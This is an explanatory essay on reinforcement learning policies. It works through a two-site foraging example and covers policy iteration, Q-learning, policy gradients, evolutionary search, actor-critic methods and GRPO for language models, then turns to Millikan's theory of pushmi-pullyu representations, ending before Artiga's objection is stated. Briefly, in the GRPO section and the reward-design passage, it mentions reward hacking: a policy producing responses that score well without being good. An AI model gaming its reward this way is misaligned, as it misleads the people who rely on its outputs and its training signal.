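# Policies as learned mappings from states to actions: what they say, how they are found, and how they relate to goals and instrumental reasoning

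## What a policy is and how it serves a goal

A policy is a rule that specifies, for every situation an agent may face, either an action or a probability for each available action. A commuter who takes the bus when it rains and cycles otherwise follows a policy, and so does a program that picks a move for each chess position. The term is used in reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how an agent can learn to behave well, by some numerical measure, by interacting with its surroundings.

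An agent that follows a good policy can behave exactly like one that works out, each time, how to get what it wants. How they differ is a question for philosophy and psychology as much as for computer science, and answering it requires a precise account of what a policy contains.

### An animal with two feeding sites

Suppose an animal can feed at two sites. Site A has berries and site B has nuts. At each time step the animal either stays where it is or walks to the other site. Staying at A earns a reward of 1, staying at B earns 2, and walking earns 0. The food never runs out and the walk always succeeds.

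This is a small Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of choices that follow one another in time. Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning*, specify such a process by six items, $M = (\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, P, r, \gamma, \mu)$:

- $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states. A state is the description of the situation on which the agent's choice depends. The animal has two, "at A" and "at B".
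- $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions, here "stay" and "leave".
- $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that the next state is $s'$ if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. For the animal every such probability is 0 or 1: leaving A leads to B with certainty.
- $r(s, a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, a single number.
- $\gamma$ (gamma) is the discount factor, at least 0 and less than 1, by which a reward shrinks for each step it lies in the future. Here it is 0.9.
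- $\mu$ (mu) gives the probability of starting in each state.

The Markov assumption is that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the current state and action. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, treat this as a restriction on the state rather than on the process, so the state has to include everything about the past that affects the future. If the berries ran out after five steps of eating, the state would have to be something like "at A, with three steps' worth of berries left" instead of just "at A".

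"Agent" is also a technical term. Sutton and Barto count everything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment, including an animal's muscles and sense organs and whatever computes the reward. The agent may know a great deal about what lies beyond the limit of its control and still be unable to achieve its goal. As they point out, a person can know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and be unable to solve it.

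### Deterministic, stochastic and history-dependent policies

The usual symbol for a policy is $\pi$ (pi). A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state, $\pi(s) = a$. The animal has two actions in each of two states, so it has four deterministic policies. A stochastic policy gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and for each state these probabilities add up to 1. An animal that tosses a coin at A to decide whether to leave, and always stays at B, follows a stochastic policy.

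All of these policies depend only on the current state, so they are called "stationary". Agarwal and colleagues define policies more broadly, allowing them to depend on the whole record of states, actions and rewards so far. "Eat at A for three steps, then leave" is one such policy, since the animal must count its steps as well as know that it is at A. The distinction depends partly on how the designer defines the state, because the state can include the memory a policy needs. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a conversational program whose state includes the transcript so far. A policy that uses only the current state of that program can still depend on everything anyone has typed.

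In *Action control, forward models and expected rewards* (2021), Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues describe a policy as mapping the agent's *estimate* of the current state to actions. In real animals and machines, that estimate can be wrong. An animal that mistakes B for A will walk away from the nuts because of an error in its estimate, not in its policy.

### Return and value

To compare policies one needs a score. The score for a run of behaviour is its return, the discounted sum of the rewards that follow:

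$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

Here $G_t$ is the return from time step $t$ onwards, $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action taken at $t$, and $k$ counts steps of delay. Without discounting, an animal that ate forever would have an infinite return under any policy that kept it fed, so return could not rank those policies. With $\gamma$ below 1, the sum is finite if the rewards are bounded. A constant reward of 1 gives a return of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 when $\gamma$ is 0.9.

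The return of a single run may depend on chance, so the theory judges a policy by the return to expect from it. The value function of a policy gives that expectation for each starting state:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,G_t \mid S_t = s,\ \pi\,\right]$$

$\mathbb{E}$ stands for the expected value, an average over the chance events in the process and in the policy, and $S_t$ is the state at time $t$. The action value adds one more condition, that the agent's action at time $t$, written $A_t$, is $a$:

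$$Q^{\pi}(s, a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,G_t \mid S_t = s,\ A_t = a,\ \pi\,\right]$$

The agent takes $a$ once, whether or not the policy would have chosen it, and follows the policy from then on.

The animal's four deterministic policies have these values:

| Policy | Value at A | Value at B |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at A, stay at B | 10 | 20 |
| Stay at A, leave B | 10 | 9 |
| Leave A, stay at B | 18 | 20 |
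| Leave A, leave B | 0 | 0 |

An animal that stays at B forever collects 2 at every step, which is worth $2/(1-0.9) = 20$. One that leaves A for B collects nothing on the walk and then receives the same nuts one step late, which is worth $0.9 \times 20 = 18$. Staying at A forever is worth only 10. By walking, the animal gives up one unit of berries now and gains one extra unit at every later step. Those extra units are worth 9 when it chooses, so walking is worth 8 more than staying.

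"Leave A, stay at B" is therefore the best of the four policies from both starting points. Using memory or chance does not improve on it. If the animal starts at A, eats there for three steps and then moves to B for good, its return is about 15.8. If it tosses a fair coin at each step to decide whether to leave A, the value at A is about 17.3. Agarwal and colleagues prove the general result that every process of this kind has a deterministic, stationary policy that does at least as well as any alternative from every state. The proof relies on the Markov property. Once the agent reaches a state, the best return it can still get does not depend on how it got there, so remembering the route gives no advantage.

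Which policy is best depends on the discount, however. If $\gamma$ were below 0.5, the animal at A would do better to stay with its berries, because the later nuts would be discounted too heavily to justify the walk.

The example also shows why reward and value must be distinguished, since leaving A earns a reward of 0 but is still the right action there. Haas, in *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind, makes the same point with coffee. Drinking the coffee may be rewarding in itself and grinding the beans almost certainly is not, but grinding has expected value as a step towards drinking. She adds that it has this value only under a certain policy. Likewise, leaving A has a value of 18 if the animal then stays at B, but 0 if it keeps leaving whichever state it is in.

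### The policy, the learning and the goal

A policy is defined by the action it gives in each state, regardless of where the policy came from. Haas describes reinforcement learning algorithms as processes for learning effective policies. Such an algorithm is distinct from the policy it produces. It uses experience to change the policy, either by estimating values first or by adjusting the policy directly. The animal's policy of "leave A, stay at B" would be the same whether the animal learned it through a season of trial and error, copied it from its mother, or inherited it.

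The goal is separate as well. The formal theory represents it as reward, which rests on what Sutton and Barto call the reward hypothesis, the assumption that everything we mean by goals and purposes comes down to maximising the expected sum of a numerical signal. A program's designer writes this signal, but it is less clear what the signal would be for an animal. Haas reports the worry of the researchers Juechems and Summerfield that nobody outside an organism assigns it rewards. The taste of an apple is a sensory observation, and the organism itself has to determine how much it is worth. The 1 and the 2 in the example are stipulated scores, and there may or may not be anything inside the animal that corresponds to them.

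A policy is good or bad only relative to a reward function, which is not part of the policy itself. Suppose the animal needs a vitamin that only the berries contain, so we score each step of staying at A as 1 and each step of staying at B as 0. The policy "leave A, stay at B" is unchanged, but its value is now 0 at both sites, the lowest possible under this scoring. If we instead multiply the original rewards by ten, it remains the best policy, with values of 180 and 200.

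Sutton and Barto recommend that designers use the reward only to express what they want achieved, and leave how to achieve it to the policy. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces, for example, might find ways to capture them even when doing so loses the game.

### Two uses of a shopping list

If a policy supplies the "how", it is natural to read it as a set of instructions. A philosophical distinction that goes back to an example by Elizabeth Anscombe makes this reading more exact. Suppose a shopping list has milk, eggs and rice on it, but the cart holds milk, eggs and pasta. Whether the list or the cart is wrong depends on what the list is for. If it is there to direct the shopping, the cart is wrong, and the shopper should swap the pasta for rice. If it is a record of what is in the cart, the list is wrong. In Anscombe's version, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts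 it, a detective following the shopper keeps the record, and he corrects the mismatch by changing his list.

Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, uses the example to define two kinds of content. A representation has descriptive content if it represents what is the case; it is accurate when the world is that way and inaccurate when it is not. A representation has directive content if it represents what is to be done; it is satisfied when somebody or something brings that about and unsatisfied otherwise. The same three words on the same slip of paper can have either content, depending on their use. (Millikan's own thesis is that some representations have both at once, which is where her title comes from.)

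Reasoning about what to do ordinarily needs both. Instrumental reasoning, also known as practical inference, is reaching an action by combining an end with beliefs about what would bring it about. Millikan's umbrella will serve as an example:

> I want to keep the rain off. There is an umbrella in the hall closet, and carrying it would do that. So I will fetch the umbrella.

The want is directive and the beliefs are descriptive. Millikan stresses that neither kind is of practical use without the other. Someone who does not mind getting wet will not act on a belief about the closet, and someone who wants to stay dry but has no idea where to find shelter will not know what to do.

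The animal at A could in principle decide in the same way. It wants as much food as it can get, the sooner the better. Leaving would take it to B, where a step yields twice as much as a step at A, so it leaves. To reason like this, it would need what Rusanen and colleagues call a forward model, which lets an agent infer the state that would follow a given action. In the terms of the decision process, the animal would be using $P$, $r$ and $\gamma$.

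### A policy without premises

Here, by contrast, is the whole of the best policy:

- At A: leave.
- At B: stay.

The policy contains nothing about berries or nuts, the rewards of 1 and 2, or the discount of 0.9. It also does not include the fact that leaving A leads to B. The English word "leave" hints at that, but it is only a label, and the policy would work exactly the same if the actions were called "action 1" and "action 2". Compared with the umbrella inference, the two entries look like conclusions with their premises removed.

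For the best policy, the action values at A are 18 for leaving and 17.2 for staying one more step; at B they are 20 for staying and 16.2 for leaving. An agent that has these four numbers only needs to pick the larger one at each site. Sutton and Barto note that it can do this "without having to know anything about the environment's dynamics". The numbers store the results of looking ahead, so the agent doesn't have to look ahead itself. The policy discards the numbers and keeps only which action had the larger one at each site.

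The policy still serves the goal in every state the animal can be in. "Leave A, stay at B" is the best policy because of three facts it leaves out: the path from A leads to B, nuts are worth more than berries, and the animal discounts the future only mildly. If one of these changed enough, a different policy would be best. So at either site, an animal that follows the policy does what an animal that wanted food and reasoned faultlessly about how to get it would do, although no entry in the policy mentions food or what any action leads to.

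## How a policy is found: search over value functions and over policies

With two sites and two actions, one can find the best policy by listing all four policies and comparing their values. This is infeasible for larger problems, because $n$ states with $m$ actions each allow $m^n$ deterministic policies. Poole and Mackworth's textbook section *Evolutionary Algorithms* describes a very small game with 250 states and four actions, which has about $10^{150}$ policies, more than there are particles in the universe. A learning algorithm therefore has to start from a guess and improve it.

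Moriarty, Schultz and Grefenstette (1999), in *Evolutionary Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning*, divide reinforcement learning methods into those that search policy space and those that search value-function space. The first kind keeps an explicit policy, changes it, and retains the changes that raise the return. The second kind keeps value estimates instead, and the agent follows the greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest estimated value in each state.

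Two operations connect the space of policies and the space of value functions. Evaluation computes a policy's value function, and greedy choice produces a policy from a value function.

### Policy iteration

Evaluation rests on the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^{\pi}(s') \Big]$$

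The value of a state is the expected reward for the next step plus the discounted value of wherever that step leads. This gives one equation per state, and together the equations determine all the values. For the policy "stay at A, leave B", the equations are $V(A) = 1 + 0.9\,V(A)$ and $V(B) = 0.9\,V(A)$, so $V(A) = 10$ and $V(B) = 9$.

Policy iteration, which Ronald Howard published in 1960, alternates evaluation with greedy choice. Starting from "stay at A, leave B", it runs as follows:

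| Policy | Values (A, B) | At A: stay or leave | At B: stay or leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at A, leave B | (10, 9) | **10** or 8.1 | **10.1** or 9 |
| Stay at A, stay at B | (10, 20) | 10 or **18** | **20** or 9 |
| Leave A, stay at B | (18, 20) | 17.2 or **18** | **20** or 16.2 |

The last two columns give the action values under each row's policy, and the bold entries make up the policy in the next row. In the third row, the bold entries match that row's own policy, so the search stops.

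The animal doesn't learn to leave A in the first round. Under the starting policy it would walk straight back from B, so B is worth only 9, which is too little to justify going there. Leaving A becomes worthwhile only after the policy at B improves.

A round of improvement can never make the policy worse. If the animal at B uses the new action once and then returns to the old policy, the first row of the table gives a value of 10.1, compared with 9 under the old policy. If it uses the new action twice before returning, it gets 2 now and a value of 10.1 one step later, for a total of $2 + 0.9 \times 10.1 = 11.09$. Using it three times gives about 11.98, and the total approaches 20 with further repetitions. In general, the greedy action in each state is worth at least as much as what the old policy did there, so each further step under the new policy raises the total or leaves it unchanged.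 *Natural Policy Gradient as Doubly Smoothed Policy Iteration* (2026) gives a proof along these lines and also shows that after $k$ rounds, the largest shortfall from the best possible value is at most $\gamma^k$ times what it was at the start.

In practice, policy iteration is often much faster than that. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that it finds the best policy in a few rounds for a problem with 50 states and 50 actions, which has about $10^{85}$ possible policies.

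### Value iteration and Q-learning

The values of the best policy, written $V^{*}$, satisfy a Bellman equation of their own, with a maximum in place of the average over the policy's actions:

$$V^{*}(s) = \max_a \Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^{*}(s') \Big]$$

Value iteration uses this equation as an update rule. Each sweep puts the current guess at the values into the right-hand side and takes the result as the next guess. For the two sites, starting from (0, 0), the sweeps give (1, 2), then (1.9, 3.8), then (3.42, 5.42). From the third sweep on, both numbers fall short of the true values, 18 and 20, by the same amount, which is $20 \times 0.9^k$ after $k$ sweeps. The shortfall drops below 1 after 29 sweeps. As the economics survey recounts, David Blackwell proved in 1965 that a sweep multiplies the largest difference between two guesses by at most $\gamma$, so the procedure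 converges to the same values from any starting guess.

The greedy policy is correct long before the value estimates are accurate. After two sweeps, the estimates are 1.9 for A and 3.8 for the state reached by leaving it. Leaving A then has an estimated value of $0.9 \times 3.8 = 3.42$, and staying has an estimated value of $1 + 0.9 \times 1.9 = 2.71$, so the animal would already leave.

Both procedures need $P$ and $r$, so they depend on a world model. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, does without the model and learns action values from experience. After taking action $a$ in state $s$, receiving reward $r$ and arriving in $s'$, the agent adjusts one number:

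$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \big]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ (alpha) sets how far a new experience moves the old estimate. Suppose it is 0.5 and all estimates start at 0. An animal that stays at B once raises $Q(B, \text{stay})$ to 1, and staying again raises it to 1.95. It then wanders over to A and walks back. The walk back earns nothing, but it ends at B, where staying has an estimate of 1.95, so $Q(A, \text{leave})$ rises to about 0.88 and the step that led to the nuts gets some of the credit for them.

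Because the rule uses a maximum, the agent can learn the values of the best policy while following a different one, but it still has to try actions that look inferior. Moriarty and colleagues report that Watkins and Peter Dayan's proof of convergence requires a separate entry for every action value, no hidden states, and infinitely many visits to every state. No realistic application meets all of these conditions.

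### The shape that all policies form

Each policy's value function is a point in value-function space, which has one axis per state. The animal's four deterministic policies lie at (10, 9), (10, 20), (18, 20) and (0, 0), where the first coordinate is the value at A. Stochastic policies fill the region between them.

Dadashi, Taïga and colleagues (2019) proved in *The Value Function Polytope in Reinforcement Learning* that this region is always a polytope, a shape with flat sides, which in their usage may have dents or cross itself. The proof builds on what they call the line theorem. If several policies agree in every state except one, their value functions lie on a straight segment, and moving along it never raises the value of one state while lowering that of another. The policy at each end of the segment acts deterministically in the state where the policies differ.

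In the example, each edge comes from fixing the action at one site and varying the probabilities at the other:

- If the animal always stays at B, the values run from (10, 20) to (18, 20).
- If it always leaves B, they run from (0, 0) to (10, 9).
- If it always stays at A, they run from (10, 9) to (10, 20).
- If it always leaves A, they run from (0, 0) to (18, 20).

The last two edges cross at about (10, 11.1), so the shape is two unequal triangles that touch at a corner. The best policy is at the top right, since no other point is higher on either axis.

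Distances in this picture do not match distances between policies. A policy of always staying at B and tossing a coin at A is halfway between two deterministic policies, but its value of 17.3 at A is about nine tenths of the way from 10 to 18. When two policies differ in more than one state, the values of their mixtures need not lie on a straight line. An equal mix of "stay at A, leave B" and "leave A, stay at B" has the animal toss a coin at both sites. Its value is only (7.25, 7.75), lower at both sites than either of the two policies, because the animal wastes half its steps walking.

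Dadashi and colleagues used the picture to trace how algorithms behave on a problem with two states and two actions. Policy iteration jumped from one deterministic policy's point to another, as it does in the two-site example when it goes from (10, 9) to (10, 20) and then to (18, 20). Value iteration left the polytope, because its intermediate numbers need not be the values of any policy. In the two-site example, its first eight sweeps all give pairs that are not the values of any policy. They also found that value iteration spends most of its time moving along the diagonal on which all values rise together. The equal shortfalls at A and B are an example of this.

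The projection from policies to points also loses information. At the crossing point (10, 11.1), the animal stays at B with probability 19/27, and its policy at A can be anything at all. Staying at A and leaving it are both worth 10 there, so the choice makes no difference to either value. A whole line of policies collapses into one point. (Dadashi and colleagues describe the policies that meet at such a crossing as agreeing in neither state, but here they agree at B.)

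Different policies can also have the same values when both are optimal. If the discount factor were 0.5, the animal at A would do equally well by staying or walking, and both policies would have the values (2, 4). Someone who knew only those values could not tell whether the animal ever moves.

These results assume that the agent can see which state it is in. *The Value Function Semi-Algebraic Set in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) extends the analysis to agents that see only part of the state. Polynomial inequalities then describe the set of value functions, so its boundaries can be curved.

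### What an error in the values can cost

A table with one entry per state is feasible for two sites but not for a board game. According to the economics survey, Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program replaced about $10^{20}$ entries with a formula that had a few dozen adjustable weights. Neural networks now serve the same purpose. Both methods only approximate the values, and a greedy policy relies completely on these estimates.

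Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, limit the damage. Suppose every estimate is within $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) of the true $V^{*}$, and the agent follows the greedy policy for the estimates. Then in no state does it lose more than

$$\frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

compared with the best policy. The 2 arises because the estimates can overrate the state to which the wrong action leads and underrate the state to which the right one leads, each by $\varepsilon$. Both states lie one step ahead, which contributes the $\gamma$. The agent may repeat such a mistake at every step from then on, so the total is up to $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the loss from a single step. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the bound is $18\varepsilon$.

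The animal can lose that much. If it overrates A by 4/9 and underrates B by 4/9, its estimates are about 18.44 and 19.56, and staying at A looks as good as leaving now, at 17.6. If it always breaks the tie by staying, it gets 10 instead of 18, a loss of 8, which is exactly $18 \times 4/9$. With any smaller error, its choices would not have changed and it would have lost nothing.

For estimates of action values, as in Q-learning, the bound is $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, or $20\varepsilon$ when $\gamma = 0.9$. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) extends the original bound to agents that take risk into account as well as the average return.

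Singh and Yee note that the guarantee does not show that a learning algorithm will reach good estimates, and that it becomes weak as $\gamma$ approaches 1. A policy with a small loss in return can also fail the task completely. This can happen when the only reward comes on reaching a distant goal and the discount is steep, because that reward then adds little to the return.

### Policy gradients

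A search in policy space begins with a policy whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers, its parameters, which together go by the symbol $\theta$ (theta). The animal could have one parameter per site, with a higher number making it more likely to leave. In a neural network the parameters are the connection weights. A policy-gradient method works out which small change in $\theta$ would raise the expected return $J$ fastest, and makes that change. Apart from a constant factor, the direction is

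$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\; Q^{\pi}(s,a) \big]$$

The first factor inside the brackets is the parameter change that would make action $a$ more probable in state $s$. The second is the return that follows from taking that action. Averaged over the states visited and the actions taken, the changes favour actions with high action values.

The agent doesn't need to know $Q^{\pi}$. REINFORCE, the oldest method of this kind, replaces $Q^{\pi}$ with the return the agent received after the action. It needs no model of the world and stores no values.

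The method learns from the actions the policy takes, so it learns slowly about actions the policy rarely takes. Suppose the animal always stays at B and leaves A with probability 0.5 at each step. The policy's value at A is then 17.3, and the slope of that value with respect to the policy's parameter at A is about 0.66. If the probability of leaving A is 0.001 instead, the slope is only about 0.08, even though the policy is much worse, with a value of 10.1 at A.

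Dadashi and colleagues saw the effect in their example. From some starting points, policy gradient spent a long time near the boundary of the polytope before it reached the best policy. *Functional Acceleration for Policy Mirror Descent* (2024) also describes suboptimal points where the search stays for a long time. A common remedy is a bonus for keeping the action probabilities spread out. In Dadashi and colleagues' experiments, this sped up the search, but the resulting policy still had some randomness and so was not quite the best.

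### Evolutionary search

Evolutionary methods try out many policies and breed from the successful ones, without calculating a direction of improvement. Moriarty and colleagues illustrate this with a grid of 25 squares, each containing a number. The agent starts in the top left corner, moves right or down at each step, and adds up the numbers until it leaves the grid. A policy is a string of 25 entries, one move per square. In a sample population of five, the policies score 8, 9, 17, 11 and 16, where 17 is the highest possible score.

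The algorithm copies each policy in proportion to its score, so the best gets about 1.4 copies on average and the worst about 0.7. It then cuts pairs of copies in two and exchanges the pieces, occasionally changes an entry at random, and tests the new generation. It never calculates the value of a particular move. For example, moving down from one of the squares leads to a penalty of 5. Policies that make this move tend to score badly and get fewer copies, so the move eventually disappears.

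Sutton and Barto think evolutionary methods are wasteful because they ignore the fact that a policy is a function from states to actions. These methods don't record which states an individual passed through or which actions it took there, and that information should usually make the search more efficient. Poole and Mackworth similarly object that an evolutionary algorithm evaluates the policy only as a whole, at the end of a run, when an agent that makes a bad move in some state ought to learn from it at once. Sutton and Barto allow an exception when the agent misperceives states, because information about them can then be misleading.

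Moriarty and colleagues base their reply on that exception. In their example, an agent starts in a red or a green state with equal probability and can move to one of two states that both look blue to it. Turning left earns 3 in one blue state and incurs a penalty in the other, while turning right earns 1 in both. Q-learning treats the two blue states as one, so it values turning left at −0.5, the average of the two results. Its policy is to enter blue from either start and turn right, which earns 1 on average. A better policy enters blue only from red, which leads to the blue state where turning left earns 3, and takes a different exit from green. This policy earns 1.875 on average. In their tests, Q-learning learned the worse policy every time, while an evolutionary algorithm consistently brought 80% of its population to the better one.

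Whiteson, Taylor and Stone (2007), in *Empirical Studies in Action Selection with Reinforcement Learning*, tested the same point in simulated robot soccer, where three players try to keep the ball from two opponents. The player with the ball receives 13 measurements of distances and angles, and either holds the ball or passes to one of its two teammates. They compared NEAT, a method that evolves neural networks, with Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning. With noisy sensors, Sarsa learned much faster, but NEAT ended with better policies, a difference that became statistically significant after 650 hours of simulated play. Without the noise, Sarsa learned faster and also ended with better policies.

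NEAT had only five runs in each condition, on a single game. Still, both studies fit the exception that Sutton and Barto had already made, and neither gives a reason to ignore states that the agent can tell apart.

An evolving population can also lose variety too early. Dadashi and colleagues tried the cross-entropy method, which samples 500 sets of parameters, keeps the best 50, and draws the next 500 from around them. The samples soon became too similar, and the search stopped before reaching the best policy. Adding fresh noise in every round prevented this.

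### Actor-critic methods

REINFORCE can be slow to favor the better of two actions when both bring positive returns, a weakness that stored values can repair. Suppose the animal always stays at B and nearly always stays at A, so the value of A is close to 10 and the value of B is close to 20. At A, leaving brings a return of 18 and staying brings about 10. Both returns are positive, so each action becomes more probable whenever the animal tries it. Leaving wins only because its larger return raises its probability more, and when returns vary by chance, that difference can take many trials to show.

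An actor-critic method trains a policy, the actor, alongside a value function, the critic. The critic estimates the expected return from the current state, which serves as a baseline. The actor learns from the difference between the return that follows an action and this baseline. That difference estimates the action's advantage, $Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$. If the critic's values are 10 for A and 20 for the state reached by leaving it, leaving has an advantage of $0.9 \times 20 - 10 = 8$ and staying has an advantage of $1 + 0.9 \times 10 - 10 = 0$, so only leaving becomes more probable. Subtracting a baseline that depends only on the state does not change the policy gradient on average, but a good baseline makes estimates of the gradient much less noisy.

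Such a method searches over value functions and policies at once. Whiteson and colleagues combined the two searches differently, by evolving the structure of the networks in which Q-learning stores its values. On two further tasks, the combination did better than both NEAT alone and Q-learning with human-designed networks.

### Language models and group-relative policy optimisation

A language model is also a policy. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. By the time reinforcement learning begins, the model has learned from large amounts of text to produce fluent continuations, so the search starts from a capable policy.

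*Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) outlines the procedure that became standard for such models in 2022. Developers collect several responses to each prompt and have people say which they prefer. They then train a second model to predict these preferences and use its predictions as the reward. They adjust the language model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an actor-critic method that limits how far one update can shift the policy. Its critic is a network about as large as the language model. According to *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), this doubles the memory and computation that training requires.

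Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues proposed in 2024, drops the critic. For each prompt the model writes a group of $G$ responses, and each response receives a reward $r_i$. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the advantage of response $i$ as

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

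where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary within the group. Say the model answers a mathematics problem four times and gets it right once, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25. The right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training makes the tokens of the right answer more probable and those of the wrong ones less so. If all four answers are right, or all four wrong, every advantage is zero and the group teaches the model nothing. A further term in the objective penalises the model for drifting too far from a fixed earlier version of itself.

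The group mean replaces the critic. It estimates the expected return from this prompt under the current policy, which is the value of the prompt as a state. The algorithm recomputes this estimate each time instead of storing it.

The saving makes credit assignment less precise. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* points out that every token in a response gets the same credit. If a solution contains a mistaken step but reaches the right answer, the mistaken step becomes more probable along with the rest. The complaint against evolutionary search, that it scores a whole run by its result, partly applies here too, although the gradient still adjusts the probability of each token in its context.

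GRPO became prominent through DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025. *CRAFT* (2026), a paper on mobile networks, calls it the de facto choice for training models to reason. *ReSum* (2026) mentions variants that change the scaling of advantages, the level at which the gradient applies, or the weight given to each sample. *GR2PO* (2026) applies the idea to robot control, where rewards arrive throughout the movement and the comparison can use discounted returns.

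The simplest source of reward is a program that checks whether the answer is correct. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this works well for mathematics and code but does not extend to open-ended tasks. A learned reward model can replace the checker, but that brings back reward hacking, in which the policy finds responses that score well without being good.

### What remains after training

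The methods leave different things behind for the agent to act from:

| Method | What remains |
|---|---|
| Value iteration | The value of each state; choosing an action also requires a world model |
| Q-learning | The value of each action in each state |
| Policy iteration | A policy and its values |
| REINFORCE, GRPO | A probability for each action |
| Actor-critic methods, including PPO | A policy and a critic; acting requires only the policy |
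| Evolutionary search | One or more policies that scored well |

An agent with stored action values retains information about the actions it rejects. In the grid of 25 squares, the table of action values records that moving right from the square above the penalty leads to a total of 15 and moving down to a total of 8. All five policies in the sample population move right there, so the population holds no information about what moving down would earn. Moriarty and colleagues note that keeping only the good moves saves space, but if the agent seldom visits a state, selection does not weed out harmful random changes to that state's entry, and a correct move can be lost. A table of action values does not have this problem, although a neural network that stores action values can also lose what it learned about rare states while it adjusts to common ones.

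A trained policy's action probabilities may not show how much better one action is than another. For an animal that will stay at B once it arrives, walking there from A is worth 18 and staying at A one more step is worth 17.2, a difference of 0.8. Suppose a policy-gradient method has trained the animal until it leaves A 99 times in 100. With enough training, that probability would come close to 1 whether the difference were 0.8 or 8. An agent that stores the two values can compute the difference and could use it to decide how carefully to check which site it is at.

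A language model trained with GRPO outputs probabilities for tokens, but no separate estimate of how well its answer is going. GRPO doesn't require the model's weights to encode such an estimate, but they may do so if that helps the model choose the next token.

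## Representations that say what is the case and what to do

A policy entry such as "At A: leave" pairs a situation with an action, so it might describe a foraging animal's surroundings, direct its movements, or do both. Whether the shopping list is a record or an order depends on how a person uses it, but nobody reads the animal's policy, so we can't classify its entries the same way. The entry can have content only if a state inside an organism, or a signal between organisms, can describe or direct without anyone intending it to.

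### How function fixes content

Millikan derives content from biological function. The proper function of a type of thing is, roughly, what past things of that type did that explains why more of them continue to be produced. A thing may rarely perform its function. Most blinks at an approaching object keep nothing out of the eye, but the few that did explain why animals still have the reflex, so keeping things out is its function. A representation can likewise fail to perform its function, and this is how Millikan explains how representations can be wrong.

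A representation stands between a mechanism that produces it and a mechanism that uses it, often called the producer and the consumer. They can belong to one animal or to two. Her definitions of the two kinds of content both refer to the consumer:

- A representation is directive if its function is to guide the consumer so that the consumer brings about a certain condition.
- A representation is descriptive if a certain condition has to hold for the consumer's response to do its job in the normal way.

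Directive content is thus an effect, and descriptive content is a precondition. Suppose someone believes there is an umbrella in the hall closet. The belief may lead them to fetch the umbrella when it rains or to conclude that Susan has returned it. Either way, the umbrella must be in the closet for the belief to help other than by luck, so the belief describes the umbrella as being there.

Millikan's main example of a representation with both kinds of content is a hen's food call. When the hen finds food she calls, and her chicks run to her and eat. The call exists because it has brought chicks to food, so it has directive content, like "come here now and eat!" It can do this only if there is food where the hen is, so it also has descriptive content, like "here's food now".

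The two contents can fail separately. If the hen calls when she has found only a pebble, the call is inaccurate, and the chicks can come but cannot eat. If she has found food but something frightens the chicks away, the call is accurate but unsatisfied.

### Why the call is not two messages

Millikan denies that the call is short for "there is food here, and come and eat it", because the parts of a conjunction can be used separately. A chick that received two messages could remember where the food was and come back later, or obey the order without forming any view about food.

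Millikan assumes that real chicks do neither. The hen's call connects directly with the chick's action, so that "where the hen finds food, there the chick will go", without first producing a belief about food that the chick then combines with a desire to eat. The chick's path varies with the position of the food, and anything in between that represents the position also sends the chick there. An animal that cannot combine purely descriptive and purely directive representations by practical inference has no use for them, so Millikan takes the two-sided kind to be more primitive than either.

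The philosopher Bauer turns this into a test. If an organism can detach one part of a representation and use it as a premise for something else, the representation is a conjunction for that organism. For example, a chick would be treating the descriptive part as a separate message if it was too full to eat but used the call to work out where its mother was likely to spend the afternoon.

A stored representation can still both describe the world and direct action. Millikan mentions evidence that a honeybee has an inner map, and that another bee's dance leads it to mark the nectar's position there. If the bee only ever uses that mark to fly to the nectar, she counts the mark as a pushmi-pullyu representation.

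She also extends the idea well beyond animal signals. Someone who intends to travel on Friday can use that intention both to make the trip and to turn down a dinner that day. The intention's directive and descriptive contents are the same, whereas those of the hen's call differ. A parent who tells a child "We don't eat peas with our fingers" is both describing a custom and enforcing it. Mallory's *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* applies the idea to the lists of numbers that language software uses to represent words.

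### Artiga's objection

The examples are so varied that one may wonder whether anything falls outside the category. Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (2014), argues that nothing does. "Teleosemantics" is the general name for theories that derive content from function, and he states Millikan's version as follows:

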